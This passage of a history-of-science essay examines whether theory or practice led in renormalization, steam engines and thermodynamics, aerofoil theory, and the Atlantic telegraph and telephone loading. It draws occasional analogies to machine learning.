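A third result was the *lattice calculation*, in which physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. The grid spacing is the cutoff, and a computer can work out the theory's predictions without a power series. The method matters most for quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons. In 1973 David Gross, Wilczek and David Politzer used Gell-Mann and Low's equations to show that this force becomes weak at short distances. At the size of a proton it is strong, so a series in powers of its strength is useless. Lattice calculations are now one of the two main ways to find the strong force's contribution to the muon's magnetism. That contribution is the largest source of uncertainty in the prediction.

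The lack of an explanation, then, had done little harm to users of QED, but it may have slowed work on the strong force. Feynman attributed the slow progress there partly to the lack of any field theory that made sense when the coupling was strong. When Wilson decided in 1963 to apply field theory to the strong force, very few people were working on the subject. If physicists had fully trusted field theory, they might have returned to it sooner, though they would still have needed the experiments of the late 1960s that revealed weakly bound objects inside the proton.

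### What stayed the same

Wilson's work did not change QED's predictions. Schwinger's term is still α/2π, and theorists still calculate the higher orders as Dyson and Feynman taught them. Dyson's argument also stands, and Fan and colleagues describe the series as asymptotic, meaning that its first terms approximate the answer well but the whole series need not converge.

Dirac's objection holds up less well. He had said that the procedure would be correct if the corrections were finite, and with a real cutoff they are. To first order, the correction is a fraction (3α/2π) ln(Λ/m) of the electron's mass. Even if QED held up to the Planck energy of about 10²⁸ electronvolts, where physicists expect gravity to alter every existing theory, the correction would be only about 18%, so Schwinger's assumption that it was small was reasonable. Wilson's explanation doesn't settle whether QED could be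 exact at *all* energies, but it makes that question less urgent.

The explanation also has no bearing on the measurement problem. *The Renormalization Group and the ε Expansion* (Wilson and Kogut, 1974) applies one formalism both to quantum fields and to critical points in classical physics, where atomic magnets point up or down and nobody needs a collapse postulate. A method that works equally well in both settings cannot depend on what a quantum state represents. Dirac had been right to separate his two classes of difficulty. Physicists still disagree about the measurement problem, which he told them not to worry about, but they largely resolved the infinities, which he thought serious, by understanding the existing theory better, without the drastic new ideas he expected.

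## Steam engines and aeroplanes: did the machine come before the theory?

The steam engine and the aeroplane are the usual examples of machines that came before their science. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021), a history of Watt's work, mentions historians who think the steam engine did more for science than science did for it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used both machines to defend building neural networks without a theory. The inventors lacked the theories that later explained their machines, but they had other science to work with, and the missing theories mattered only for some purposes.

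### An engine driven by the atmosphere

Thomas Newcomen built his first engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. The pump rods hung from one end of a rocking beam, and their weight pulled up the piston at the other end while steam filled the cylinder. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, which raised the water. The engine made 12 strokes a minute, each lifting 10 gallons by 51 yards. Carr (2011) calculates in *Rediscovering Reciprocating Steam* that this amounts to 4.6 horsepower.

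This design depended on atmospheric pressure, which scientists had discovered only in the previous century. Evangelista Torricelli, Blaise Pascal and Otto von Guericke had shown that air has weight and presses on anything with a vacuum behind it, and in 1690 Denis Papin had moved a piston by condensing steam under it. Historians do not know how much of this Newcomen had read.

Nobody had a theory of how heat produces work. According to Yamamoto's *Historical Development in the Thought of Thermal Science* (2018), people at the time thought the vacuum did the work and heat only helped to make the vacuum. They therefore had little reason to ask how much work a bushel of coal could do in principle. In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton measured fifteen engines near Newcastle and found that they raised an average of 5.59 million pounds of water by one foot per bushel. Engineers called this measure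 the *duty*. Carr calculates that such engines turned 0.8% of the coal's energy into useful work.

Smeaton then built an experimental engine at his home and made 130 tests, varying one factor at a time, as Masterton (2024) recounts in *Smeaton vs Watt*. He adjusted the load on the piston, the timing of the valves, the shape of the water jet and the type of coal, much as developers now tune hyperparameters. His engine at Long Benton colliery, built in 1772, was 25% more efficient than any before it. *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine (Appendix G)* credits him with raising the duty by nearly half through better proportions alone. Within a few years, James Watt had made an engine three times as efficient as Smeaton's by changing the design.

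### What Watt owed to the physics of heat

In 1763 Watt, an instrument maker for the University of Glasgow, repaired the university's model of a Newcomen engine. The model's boiler was large for its cylinder but still could not supply enough steam. Watt reasoned that the cold cylinder wall was condensing steam before it could do any work, and that a small cylinder has more wall for its volume than a large one. Halving every dimension doubles the share of steam wasted. He measured how much water expands when it boils (about 1,600 times) and found that the engine used five times as much steam as it needed to fill the cylinder.

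Watt had two conflicting requirements. The cylinder had to stay hot to save steam, but it had to become cold to produce a good vacuum, since otherwise the warm water inside would give off vapour that pushed back against the piston. In 1765 he realised that he could condense the steam in a separate vessel, which would stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

Joseph Black, a chemist at Glasgow and a friend of Watt's, had discovered *latent heat*, the heat that water absorbs as it boils without getting hotter. Boiling away a gram of water takes 540 calories, more than five times as much as heating it from freezing to boiling. Black said in his lectures that Watt had got the idea for the condenser from this discovery. John Robison, who edited the lectures, wrote that Watt had attended two of Black's courses and had credited his improvements to Black's teaching.

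Watt denied both claims. In his *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine*, he wrote that he had never attended the lectures. He thanked Black for explaining latent heat to him in conversation but said his improvements had not come from that explanation. He listed facts that others had established earlier, including that cold bodies condense steam and that water boils at low temperatures in a vacuum. He also quoted Black's testimony from a patent trial in 1796–97, which named Watt as "the sole inventor".

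Yamamoto goes further and denies that Watt learned about latent heat from Black at all, which is hard to reconcile with Watt's thanks to Black. Perhaps Watt noticed the effect himself and Black explained it. The reasoning behind the condenser does not require latent heat, which only explains why the wasted steam took so much fuel to make. It does require the fact that water boils at a lower temperature in a vacuum, which Watt attributed to experiments by William Cullen and others. So Watt probably owed Black little for the idea, but he relied on scientists' measurements and made more of his own.

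Watt also relied on Boyle's law. In 1782 he patented a way to save steam by closing the inlet after a quarter of the stroke and letting the trapped steam push the piston the rest of the way. He assumed that the steam's pressure would fall in inverse proportion to its volume, as Robert Boyle had found for air. On that assumption, a quarter of the steam does (1 + ln 4)/4, or about 60%, of the work of a full cylinder. Watt's own calculation, done by addition, gave more than 57%.

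### Carnot's limit

In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published a short book that asked whether engines could go on improving forever. He answered with an imaginary engine that repeats four steps on a gas in a cylinder:

1. The gas expands while touching a hot body, which keeps its temperature constant.
2. The gas expands further on its own and cools to the temperature of a cold body.
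3. The piston compresses the gas while it touches the cold body, which takes up the heat.
4. The piston compresses the gas on its own until it is as hot as at the start.

This engine can run backwards, using work to move heat from the cold body to the hot one. Suppose a better engine produced more work from the same heat. Part of that work could drive Carnot's engine backwards and return all the heat to the hot body, and the rest would be work from nothing. Carnot concluded that no engine can do better than a reversible one, and that the maximum work from a given amount of heat depends on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam, air or alcohol vapour.

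Carnot wrongly treated heat as an indestructible substance that does work as it falls from hot to cold, like water turning a mill wheel. An engine actually turns some of the heat into work. Around 1850, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) showed that Carnot's conclusion holds without this premise. In their version, an engine more efficient than his ideal one could be used to move heat from cold to hot with no other effect, which never happens. Clausius later used the principle to define entropy, as *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) explains.

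They also made the limit easy to calculate. On a temperature scale that starts at absolute zero, a reversible engine takes in heat Q_h and gives out heat Q_c in proportion to the temperatures T_h and T_c. The work is the difference between the two, so

maximum efficiency = (Q_h − Q_c)/Q_h = 1 − T_c/T_h

For steam at 373 K (100°C) and a condenser at 303 K (30°C), this is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. The table compares it with the efficiencies of engines of the time. Carr calculated the first, second and fourth, and the other two follow from the recorded duties if the coal was similar.

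| Engine | Duty (million foot-pounds per bushel) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines, average of 15 | 5.59 | 0.8% |
| Smeaton's Long Benton engine | 9.45 | 1.4% |
| Watt engines in Cornwall, average of 17 (1793) | 19.6 | 2.8% |
| Watt engine at Wheal Butson (1792) | 33.0 | 4.7% |
| Best Cornish engines known to Carnot (1824) | 65 | 8.8% |
| Carnot's limit for 373 K and 303 K | | 19% |

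The Wheal Butson figure comes from Watt, whose firm charged customers according to the fuel they saved. The 1793 average from *The Cornish Pumping Engine* is probably more typical. The comparison with Carnot's limit also makes the engines look slightly worse than they were, because their efficiencies include losses in the boiler and the pump, while the limit applies only to heat that reaches the steam. The engines of 1824 had a higher limit because they used hotter steam. At six atmospheres, water boils at about 160°C, and with a condenser at 40°C the limit is 28%.

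Carnot's theory explains why high-pressure steam saves coal, since steam at higher pressure is hotter. It also explains why Watt was right to let the steam expand, because any drop in temperature that does no work is wasted. But Cornish engineers were already using both methods. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes the improvements after Watt as incremental and empirical, and Carnot's book can't have guided them because almost nobody read it. In the mid-1840s Thomson asked for it in every Paris bookshop he could think of, and he did not see a copy until the end of 1848. The duty of the best engines had risen more than tenfold before anyone applied the theory. The common claim that the steam engine came before the theory is therefore correct about thermodynamics, though not about science in general.

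### What thermodynamics made possible

Carnot's theory let engineers rule out some approaches. Inventors had built engines that used alcohol vapour instead of steam, hoping to get more work from the same heat, but Carnot's argument shows that changing the fluid cannot raise the maximum efficiency. The theory also showed where the largest loss was. Burning coal easily reaches 1,000°C, and an engine able to use heat at that temperature, with cooling water at 10°C, could turn at most 78% of it into work. A steam engine loses most of that potential work when heat passes from the fire to the much cooler boiler.

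Two German engineers built new machines on this basis. Carl von Linde, a professor in Munich, treated a refrigerator as a heat engine running backwards. The most heat it can remove per unit of work is T_c/(T_h − T_c). For a cold store at −10°C (263 K) that gives off its heat at 30°C (303 K), this is 263/40, or about 6.6 units. In the 1870s Linde used such calculations to see how far existing machines fell short of this limit, and designed better ones, which he sold to breweries.

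His student Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine as close as possible to Carnot's. He planned to compress air until it was hot enough to ignite the fuel, then burn the fuel so gradually that the temperature stayed constant. He had to abandon constant-temperature burning because such an engine would have produced barely enough work to overcome its own friction. After about four years of trials, his engine of 1897 turned about 26% of the fuel's energy into work. Thermodynamics gave Diesel a reason to expect a large improvement, but he still had to find a workable design by experiment.

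### Why boilers exploded

Higher pressure made engines more efficient but burst boilers. Watt rarely used steam at more than 7 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure, which Carr attributes to weak boilers and leaky seals. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler is pr/t, where p is the pressure, r the radius and t the plate thickness. At a pressure of about seven atmospheres, a boiler with a radius of 0.5 metres and plates 6 millimetres thick has a wall stress of 58 megapascals. Sound wrought iron can bear several times as much, but corrosion, bad riveting or overheating can weaken it until that stress is dangerous. Doubling the radius doubles the stress, so a design that was safe at one size could be dangerous at a larger one. The first Atlantic telegraph later failed for a similar reason, when its builders extended methods that had worked on shorter cables.

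American steamboats used high-pressure engines, and boiler explosions killed many passengers. In 1824 members of the US House of Representatives discussed a ban, but they had almost no information about engines and boilers, and the resolution died, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. That year, craftsmen and inventors in Philadelphia founded the Franklin Institute, which later experimented on boilers for the US Treasury and published its first report on them in 1836.

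One popular theory was that hot boiler plates split water into gases, which then exploded. The Institute's committee concluded that this was impossible. According to the historian John Burke's account, quoted in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, the committee also found that gauge cocks, the taps crews used to check the water level, were unreliable. The water level mattered because plates above the water can overheat and weaken. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, with pressure limits and federal inspectors. In Britain, many engine makers had little scientific training, according to Electric Scotland. The engineer William Fairbairn investigated explosions there and campaigned for better construction.

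Carnot's theory would not have saved these passengers, because what engineers needed to know was how strong hot iron is and how to tell when a boiler is short of water. The Institute could study both with ordinary experiments. Ignorance was only part of the problem, since Congress took 16 years after the first report to pass an effective law.

### The Wright brothers' tables

Wilbur and Orville Wright had no theory of how a wing produces lift, but they did have a formula:

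lift = k × V² × S × C

Here V is the speed of the air in miles per hour, S is the wing's area in square feet, and k is the pressure of a one-mile-per-hour wind on a flat plate facing it. C depends on the wing's shape and angle. The Wrights took C from tables by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal and used the accepted k of 0.005. Engineers called k "Smeaton's coefficient", after the same Smeaton who had improved Newcomen's engine. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes, however, that others derived it from data in one of his papers.

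The formula is an empirical law, and it greatly overpredicted the lift of the Wrights' 1901 glider. They designed the glider to lift itself and a pilot, 250 pounds in all, in a 15-mile-per-hour wind at an angle of 5 degrees, but it barely lifted its own 100 pounds at a much steeper angle. According to NASA, it produced a third of the predicted lift.

In *Dayton, October 6, 1901*, a letter to the engineer Octave Chanute, Wilbur pointed out that Samuel Langley's measurements put k at about two-thirds of Smeaton's value, and that two other sources roughly agreed. He saw "no good reason" to use more than 0.0033, which is close to the modern figure of 0.00326. Chanute's reply, *Chicago, October 12, 1901*, gave published values ranging from 0.0033 to 0.00492. These letters show that better values were already in print, although popular accounts say that the coefficient had gone unquestioned for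 almost 150 years.

Correcting k to 0.0033 lowers the predicted lift from 250 pounds to 165, but the glider produced only about a third of the original prediction, or 83 pounds. The Wrights therefore built a wind tunnel to measure C. Their lift balance compared the force on a small metal wing with the force on flat plates in the same airstream, so the speed and the disputed coefficient k cancelled out. They tried more than 200 shapes and tested 57 of them thoroughly, according to *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*.

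Lilienthal's tables turned out to be largely correct, as *Kitty Hawk in a Box* relates, but they described his wing, which had a different shape from the Wrights'. The tunnel tests showed that long, narrow wings do better than short, deep ones. The span of the 1901 glider was about three times the depth of its wings from front to back, and in the 1902 glider the Wrights raised this ratio to more than six. The new glider flew well, and a powered aeroplane followed in 1903. The Wrights had measured the advantage of narrow wings but still could not explain it.

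### Circulation and lift

Air moves faster over the top of a wing than underneath it, and faster air has lower pressure. Circulation theory uses this difference in speed to calculate lift. To find the *circulation*, Γ, one divides a closed loop around the wing into short pieces, multiplies the length of each piece by the speed of the air along it, and adds up the results. The total measures how much faster the air moves above the wing than below it, and does not require any air to travel around the wing.

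Consider a thin wing with a depth of c. The oncoming air has speed V, and it flows at V + u above the wing and V − u below. The two sides of the loop run in opposite directions, so

Γ = (V + u)c − (V − u)c = 2uc

For air of density ρ, Bernoulli's equation gives the pressure difference between the two sides:

½ρ(V + u)² − ½ρ(V − u)² = 2ρVu

Multiplying this by the depth c gives the lift on each metre of span:

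lift per metre = 2ρVuc = ρVΓ

Suppose a wing measures 1.5 metres from front to back and flies at 50 metres per second through air with a density of 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre. If u is 6.67 metres per second, the circulation Γ is 20 square metres per second and the lift is 1.225 × 50 × 20, or 1,225 newtons per metre of span. Ten metres of this wing would support about 1,250 kilograms, ignoring losses at the tips.

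The formula is useful only if Γ is known, but the equations for a fluid without friction allow any value. The German mathematician Wilhelm Kutta, who published his first results in 1902, chose the one value for which air leaves the sharp rear edge smoothly. For a flat plate at an angle α to the wind, this gives Γ = πcV sin α, so the wing in the example would need an angle of about 5 degrees.

British scientists preferred a theory based on work by Lord Rayleigh, in which the air breaks away from the front and rear edges of the wing and leaves a wake of dead air behind it. Rayleigh's formula for the force on a flat plate is

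force per metre = ρV²c × π sin α/(4 + π sin α)

For the same plate at the same angle, this is about 290 newtons, less than a quarter of the other result. The lift of real wings at small angles is much closer to the larger figure.

### Why the British resisted

The sociologist David Bloor tells the history of this dispute in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011). He found that British experts knew of the German work but considered it unattractive and unhelpful, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's description of his research project, *Rival Theories of Aerofoil, 1904–26*. The British experts kept resisting it for more than a decade after discovering the failings of their own theory.

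They had good reasons. Circulation theory treats air as a *perfect fluid*, one with no viscosity (internal friction), but real air has some. Kelvin had also proved that in a perfect fluid the circulation around a loop of moving fluid never changes. An aeroplane starts from rest in still air, where the circulation is zero, so its wing could apparently never acquire any lift. If nothing can create circulation, any that exists must have been there since the Creation. Johnson (2012), a critic of circulation theory, reports from Bloor's book that the mathematician Horace Lamb made fun of this theological implication in 1924. The perfect-fluid theory also predicted that a very long wing would have no drag, which engineers knew to be false.

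The British also knew what a first-principles theory would look like. Leonard Bairstow, a leading critic, told a meeting in 1923 that he wanted to deduce all the main facts about a wing from the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluids with viscosity. (Johnson's *the enigma of aerofoil 3* quotes Bloor's account of the speech.) By comparison, Kutta's rule about the rear edge looked like an assumption chosen because it gave the right answer. Dirac later made much the same complaint about renormalization.

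In Göttingen, Ludwig Prandtl used the perfect fluid as an approximation. He had argued in 1904 that viscosity matters mainly in a thin *boundary layer* next to the wing's surface, and that the air outside it behaves almost like a perfect fluid. The boundary layer also helps to answer the objection from Kelvin's theorem. When a wing starts to move, viscosity makes the air roll up into a vortex at the rear edge, and the wing leaves this vortex behind. The circulation around the wing is equal and opposite to that of the vortex, so the total around a large loop that contains both is still zero.

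Prandtl's group then extended the theory to wings of limited span. High-pressure air from below spills around the tips and forms trailing vortices, and the energy that goes into them appears as drag. For the best distribution of lift along the span, this extra drag is

C_D = C_L²/(πA)

where C_L and C_D are the modern coefficients of lift and drag, and A is the ratio of span to depth. When C_L is 1, C_D is 0.106 for a ratio of 3 and 0.053 for a ratio of 6. The drag is halved, which is much of the reason the Wrights' narrow wings did better. With this formula, designers could use tests on one wing to predict the performance of another with different proportions, and did not have to build and test each one.

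Bloor attributes the disagreement to the two groups' training. Mathematical physicists from Cambridge dominated British aerodynamics, while Prandtl and his colleagues were mathematically skilled engineers from Germany's technical colleges. The British wanted to derive lift from the true equations of air, and the Germans wanted a calculation method accurate enough for design. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, had worked out the basic idea of circulation in the 1890s, but without usable mathematics. He sat on the government's Advisory Committee for Aeronautics but made no headway and soon resigned, according to Starr's review of *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*.

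It is hard to say how much harm the delay did. Starr writes that during the First World War designers outside Germany stayed with thin, concave wings, which were weaker and less efficient than they needed to be. But the Germans owed their better wings partly to wind-tunnel tests, and British aircraft remained competitive throughout the war. According to a Flying magazine article on Bloor's book, manufacturers built tens of thousands of aeroplanes without worrying about why wings work. It is more certain that British designers spent years without a quick way to compare wings on paper.

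Hermann Glauert, who worked at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough, did most to change British opinion. He kept up with the research in Göttingen. *Hermann Glauert FRS, FRAeS (1892–1934)* calls his 1926 textbook on the theory a classic. By about then, the British had accepted that the German approach was better.

The critics were right that circulation theory was incomplete. For example, it does not predict the angle at which a wing stalls, because that depends on how the boundary layer separates from the surface. But they were wrong to treat an incomplete derivation as a reason not to use the theory at small angles, where wind-tunnel measurements supported it. Bairstow's plan to calculate everything from the Navier-Stokes equations required modern computers, and by the time those existed, engineers had been designing wings with circulation theory for decades.

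## The Atlantic telegraph: practical knowledge taken beyond its tested range

In August 1858 the Atlantic Telegraph Company completed a cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. It was nearly 2,000 miles long, more than six times the length of any earlier undersea cable, and it failed within a month. Three years earlier, William Thomson, one of the physicists who rebuilt Carnot's theory of engines, had warned that long cables would be far slower than short ones. His formula was right for undersea telegraphs, but in the 1880s a leading engineer applied it to telephone lines, where it gave wrong answers.

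### Why long cables are slow

An undersea cable of the 1850s was a copper wire covered in gutta-percha, a natural latex, and surrounded by seawater. Seawater conducts electricity, so the wire and the water act like the two plates of a capacitor, a device that stores charge. A current must charge the cable as it travels, and the charge takes time to drain afterwards. A sharp pulse therefore arrives as a gradual rise and fall in current, and pulses sent too close together merge. Engineers called this effect *retardation*.

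Thomson worked out the theory in letters to the physicist George Stokes in 1854. The opening of his 1855 paper, reproduced in Superphysics' *Vortex Atoms*, gives a practical purpose, which was to estimate the dimensions of cables for long distances. Let each mile of cable have resistance R and capacitance C (the charge it stores per volt). The current i at any point depends on how steeply the voltage V falls along the cable, and the voltage rises wherever more current flows in than out:

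i = −(1/R) ∂V/∂x and C ∂V/∂t = −∂i/∂x

Putting the first equation into the second gives

∂V/∂t = (1/RC) ∂²V/∂x²

This is also the equation for heat spreading along a metal bar. According to Europhysics News (2004), the delay before a detectable current arrives is proportional to both the total resistance and the total capacitance. Both are proportional to the cable's length ℓ, so the delay grows as RCℓ², where R and C are the resistance and capacitance per unit length. People called this the *law of squares*.

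A 200-mile cable with 10 ohms of resistance and 0.3 microfarads of capacitance per mile has a total resistance of 2,000 ohms and a total capacitance of 60 microfarads, which multiply to 0.12 seconds. The current at the far end reaches half its final strength after about 14% of that time, or 0.017 seconds. A cable ten times as long has ten times the resistance and ten times the capacitance, so the same rise takes a hundred times as long, or 1.7 seconds. A stronger battery makes the current larger at every moment but does not shorten the rise.

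A thicker cable does help. As Moyle (2015) explains in *The Telegraphic Life*, the capacitance depends on the ratio between the diameters of the insulation and the wire, so enlarging both in the same proportion lowers the resistance without changing the capacitance. But a cable ten times as long has to be ten times as thick to make up for its length, which takes a hundred times as much material per mile.

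Thomson applied the law to a 300-mile line under the Black Sea, which carried about five words a minute. An Atlantic cable of the same thickness would be six times as long, so it would be 36 times slower and carry about one word every seven minutes, too slow for any investor to pay for.

### Whitehouse's experiments

Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electrical research, set out to refute the law. One of the cable's promoters gave him money and access to new cables awaiting shipment. These contained several separately insulated wires, so he could test long circuits on land. In August 1856 he called the law "a fiction of the schools" and reported the measurements below (Hunt, 2020, *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*). The last two columns extrapolate from his shortest circuit.

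| Length (miles) | Measured delay (seconds) | If proportional to length | If proportional to length squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 498 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 2.9 |
| 1,020 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 12.1 |

The measurements are much closer to simple proportion. When Whitehouse doubled the length of the wire from 500 to 1,000 miles, the number of pulses it could carry in a given time fell from 350 to 270, whereas the law implied fewer than 90. When he sent a current along three wires at once, the delay nearly doubled, so he concluded that thicker wires would not help.

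Thomson first replied that the results must agree with his theory, although he couldn't yet say how. After studying the details, he argued that Whitehouse had not tested the law. The measured delay also depended on batteries that weakened in use and on receivers that needed a fairly strong current. Together, three separate wires have a third of the resistance of one wire but three times the capacitance, so the product is unchanged. A single wire with three times the copper and insulation enlarged to match would cut the delay to a third. Hunt adds that Whitehouse sent regular reversals of current instead of the irregular pulses that spell words. An instrument can count a regular beat even when the pulses are too blurred to read as letters.

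But Thomson's first forecast had been wrong too. It was about twenty times too low because, although the law of squares held, he had started from a bad measurement. He now calculated that poor instruments had slowed the Black Sea line, which could have carried about 100 words a minute. On this basis, an Atlantic cable could carry 17 letters a minute, or nearly three words. Anyone who extrapolates from small cases to large ones, as developers of machine learning now do, can make the same mistake.

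Whitehouse treated this concession as a victory. The promoters had welcomed his results because fear of retardation was keeping investors away. They made him the company's electrician, with a salary of £1,000 a year and a share of future profits.

### A cable made in a hurry

Cyrus Field, the American businessman who led the project, had promised to lay the cable in the summer of 1857, less than a year after founding the company. Whitehouse asked for three months to test samples, and by his account Field answered, "Pooh, nonsense." A committee of three, none of them a cable engineer, chose a design with 107 pounds of copper per nautical mile. The chief engineer, Charles Bright, later said he had wanted nearly four times as much. The company then published a booklet claiming that thin wires carried signals faster than thick ones. Michael Faraday, the leading electrical scientist of the day,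 also said so in public. He had noticed that a thicker wire stores more charge but overlooked its lower resistance.

Early in 1857 Thomson, by then a director, measured copper wire from several suppliers and found that some samples conducted nearly twice as well as others of supposedly equal purity. Poor copper could therefore almost double the delay. It was too late to change the 2,500 miles of cable already in production, but he persuaded the board to set a standard for the next order. Hunt describes this as the first contract to specify a cable's electrical qualities.

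The finished cable was also damaged in storage and transit. Part of it lay in the sun at Greenwich on unusually hot days, which melted the gutta-percha along many miles and let the copper sink away from the centre, leaving only a thin layer of insulation on one side. After the cable broke twice during laying in 1857, the company kept the rest in open sheds over the winter, where Whitehouse's staff repeatedly cut and rejoined it for experiments. In June 1858 an Atlantic storm threw it about in the ship's hold.

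Before the first attempt, engineers had joined the two halves of the cable and sent signals through its full length. Samuel Morse, the American telegraph pioneer, had promised investors ten words a minute, but he reported 20 words in 16 minutes, or 1.25 words a minute.

### One month of service

The company's ships completed the line on 5 August 1858. Whitehouse planned to send pulses from induction coils five feet long and to receive them with relays, electromagnetic switches that recorded each signal on paper tape. The relays hardly worked. Thomson later testified that the longest word the Irish station received entirely by relay was "be". The operators switched to Thomson's *mirror galvanometer*, in which a weak current turns a tiny magnet and mirror, moving a spot of light across a scale. On 10 August they used it to read the first intelligible words from Newfoundland, "Repeat, please."

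Queen Victoria's 99-word message to the American president took more than 16 hours to send, partly because a crew was lifting the cable in the harbour to look for damage. Hunt (1996), in *Scientists, engineers and Wildman Whitehouse*, reports that the Newfoundland operators repeated it back in 67 minutes, or about 1.5 words a minute. The later inquiry found similar rates of one word a minute with a relay and two with the galvanometer. These rates are fairly close to Thomson's corrected estimate of nearly three, given that the cable was damaged.

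The coils put a high voltage on the cable, though historians disagree about how high. Moyle repeats the figure of 2,000 volts given in many books, but Hunt could find no basis for it. Cromwell Varley, an engineer who tested the coils in Ireland, judged from the length of their sparks that they produced more than 10,000 volts. According to *Engineering Wonders of the World*, Thomson said that twenty battery cells would have been enough with a mirror galvanometer at each end. Cells of the type he meant give about one volt each.

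Whitehouse believed that the damage was close to the Irish shore. He had no standard resistances, so he was guessing. Engineers who know the resistance of a mile of wire can estimate how far away a leak is by measuring the resistance from one end. Thomson and Varley did this and placed the main fault hundreds of miles out, in water too deep for repairs. By then the board had dismissed Whitehouse for disobeying orders. On 31 August the British government used the cable to cancel the sailing of two regiments from Canada, which saved about £50,000. After 1 September, only isolated words got through.

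### Who was to blame

The company's officials blamed Whitehouse, and his coils probably did make matters worse, since a high voltage forces current through weak spots in the insulation and enlarges them. Whitehouse admitted that strong currents would enlarge faults already in a cable. But Hunt argues that he was also convenient to blame. Field, Bright and the manufacturers shared responsibility for the haste and poor workmanship, but they mattered more to the future of the industry. Whitehouse used his own instruments and units, which nobody else had adopted, so the others could disown him without casting doubt on their own methods.

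Hunt also rejects the common description of the dispute as one between a practical man and a theorist. Whitehouse had never run a working telegraph, and experienced cable engineers agreed with Thomson that thick wires were better. But the engineers lacked experience with cables this long. A magazine article of the time, republished by Dickens Journals Online, called the success of the first cable across the Channel "a fortunate accident" and said that promoters then built cables by "rule of thumb" for places where they could not work.

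After a cable to India through the Red Sea also failed, the government and the company set up a joint inquiry. By April 1861 companies had laid 11,364 miles of undersea cable, but only a little over 3,000 miles still worked, according to Dickens Journals Online. The committee's report blamed the Atlantic failure on a design made without experimental data, hasty and badly supervised manufacture, and careless handling. It concluded that "adequate preliminary investigation" could have prevented such failures, as quoted in PBS's *The Committee of Inquiry*. The company had chosen four of the committee's eight members, including the company's own secretary, and Hunt considers the committee stacked against Whitehouse. Still, the report spread the blame more widely than the company had in 1858.

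The law of squares had predicted slow signalling but not the cable's failure. The two problems were connected, because the cable retarded every signal and Whitehouse used powerful pulses to drive his relays through it, which the damaged insulation could not withstand.

### The cable of 1866

*Redeeming Failure* (2020), another chapter of Hunt's history, describes how the inquiry's report became the industry's "bible". Engineers adopted common units of resistance, tested cables under water during manufacture and specified the quality of their materials. The company ordered a new cable with 300 pounds of copper and 400 pounds of gutta-percha per nautical mile. The first attempt to lay it failed in 1865, when the cable broke in mid-ocean. In 1866 the steamship *Great Eastern* laid another, and its crew then recovered the broken one and completed it.

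The new cable carried about eight words a minute at first, and operators later raised the rate. Thomson's formula accounts for part of the improvement over the 1858 cable. The extra copper reduced the resistance per mile to about 36% of the 1858 value, while the new proportions raised the capacitance by about 28%, so the delay fell to less than half. Purer copper reduced it further. The rest of the improvement came from sound insulation and from using sensitive receivers with weak currents at both ends.

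Thomson could give this warning because his theory showed how resistance and capacitance combine to delay a signal. On a short cable the delay is too brief to notice, so engineers had no reason from experience to worry about it. The theory predicted that the delay would become the main limit on long cables, and it showed which properties of the cable engineers needed to change.

### Preece and the telephone

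William Preece, one of Whitehouse's harshest critics, later made the opposite mistake. In 1858 he wrote to *The Engineer* as an anonymous "Telegraph Engineer and Practical Electrician", calling the case for thin wires "an absurd and ridiculous theory". Hunt has since identified him as the writer from a manuscript. By the 1880s Preece was the chief electrician of the British Post Office, which ran the country's telegraphs. In 1887 he argued that a line's total resistance times its total capacitance also set the limit on how far people could talk by telephone.

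Thomson's equation leaves out *inductance*, the effect by which a current's magnetic field opposes any change in the current. *Kirchhoff's Theory* explains that capacitance limited the signalling speed of long undersea lines so much that inductance had no noticeable effect. The effect of inductance grows with frequency, and these cables carried only a few pulses per second, while the human voice contains frequencies of hundreds or thousands of cycles per second.

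Preece knew about inductance but thought it was harmful. He had some evidence for this, since iron wires have more inductance than copper ones and were worse for telephones. But iron wires also have more resistance, which weakens the signal.

Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught former telegraph clerk, included both inductance L and leakage through the insulation, G:

−∂V/∂x = Ri + L ∂i/∂t and −∂i/∂x = GV + C ∂V/∂t

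In 1887 Heaviside showed that if L/R = C/G, every frequency travels at the same speed and weakens at the same rate, so speech arrives fainter but undistorted. Real lines leak very little current, which makes C/G much larger than L/R. Heaviside proposed correcting this by adding inductance, which Preece wanted to avoid. Making the insulation worse could also meet the condition, but it would weaken the signal further. Preece used his position to block a paper on telephone circuits by Heaviside and his brother Arthur, who worked for the Post Office.

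The table shows the share of the voltage that each of the two theories predicts will remain after 300 miles along a pair of copper wires on poles. The calculations use round values of 10 ohms, 3.7 millihenries and 0.0084 microfarads per mile and assume no leakage.

| Calculation | Low tone (250 cycles per second) | High tone (1,000 cycles per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson's equation, without inductance | 9% | 0.8% |
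| Heaviside's equations | 16% | 11% |
| Heaviside's equations, with four times the inductance | 33% | 32% |

The line's own inductance preserves most of the balance between the high and low tones, and adding more inductance makes both louder and almost equal. If Thomson's equation applied here, the high tone would arrive less than a tenth as strong as the low one, and speech would be badly muffled.

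Engineers took more than a decade to use this result. In 1899 George Campbell of the telephone company AT&T and Michael Pupin of Columbia University separately worked out how to add inductance with coils placed at intervals along a line. The spacing matters because coils that are too far apart reflect the higher tones back towards the speaker. Telephone companies began installing these *loading coils* in 1900, and the coils greatly increased how far apart people could talk.

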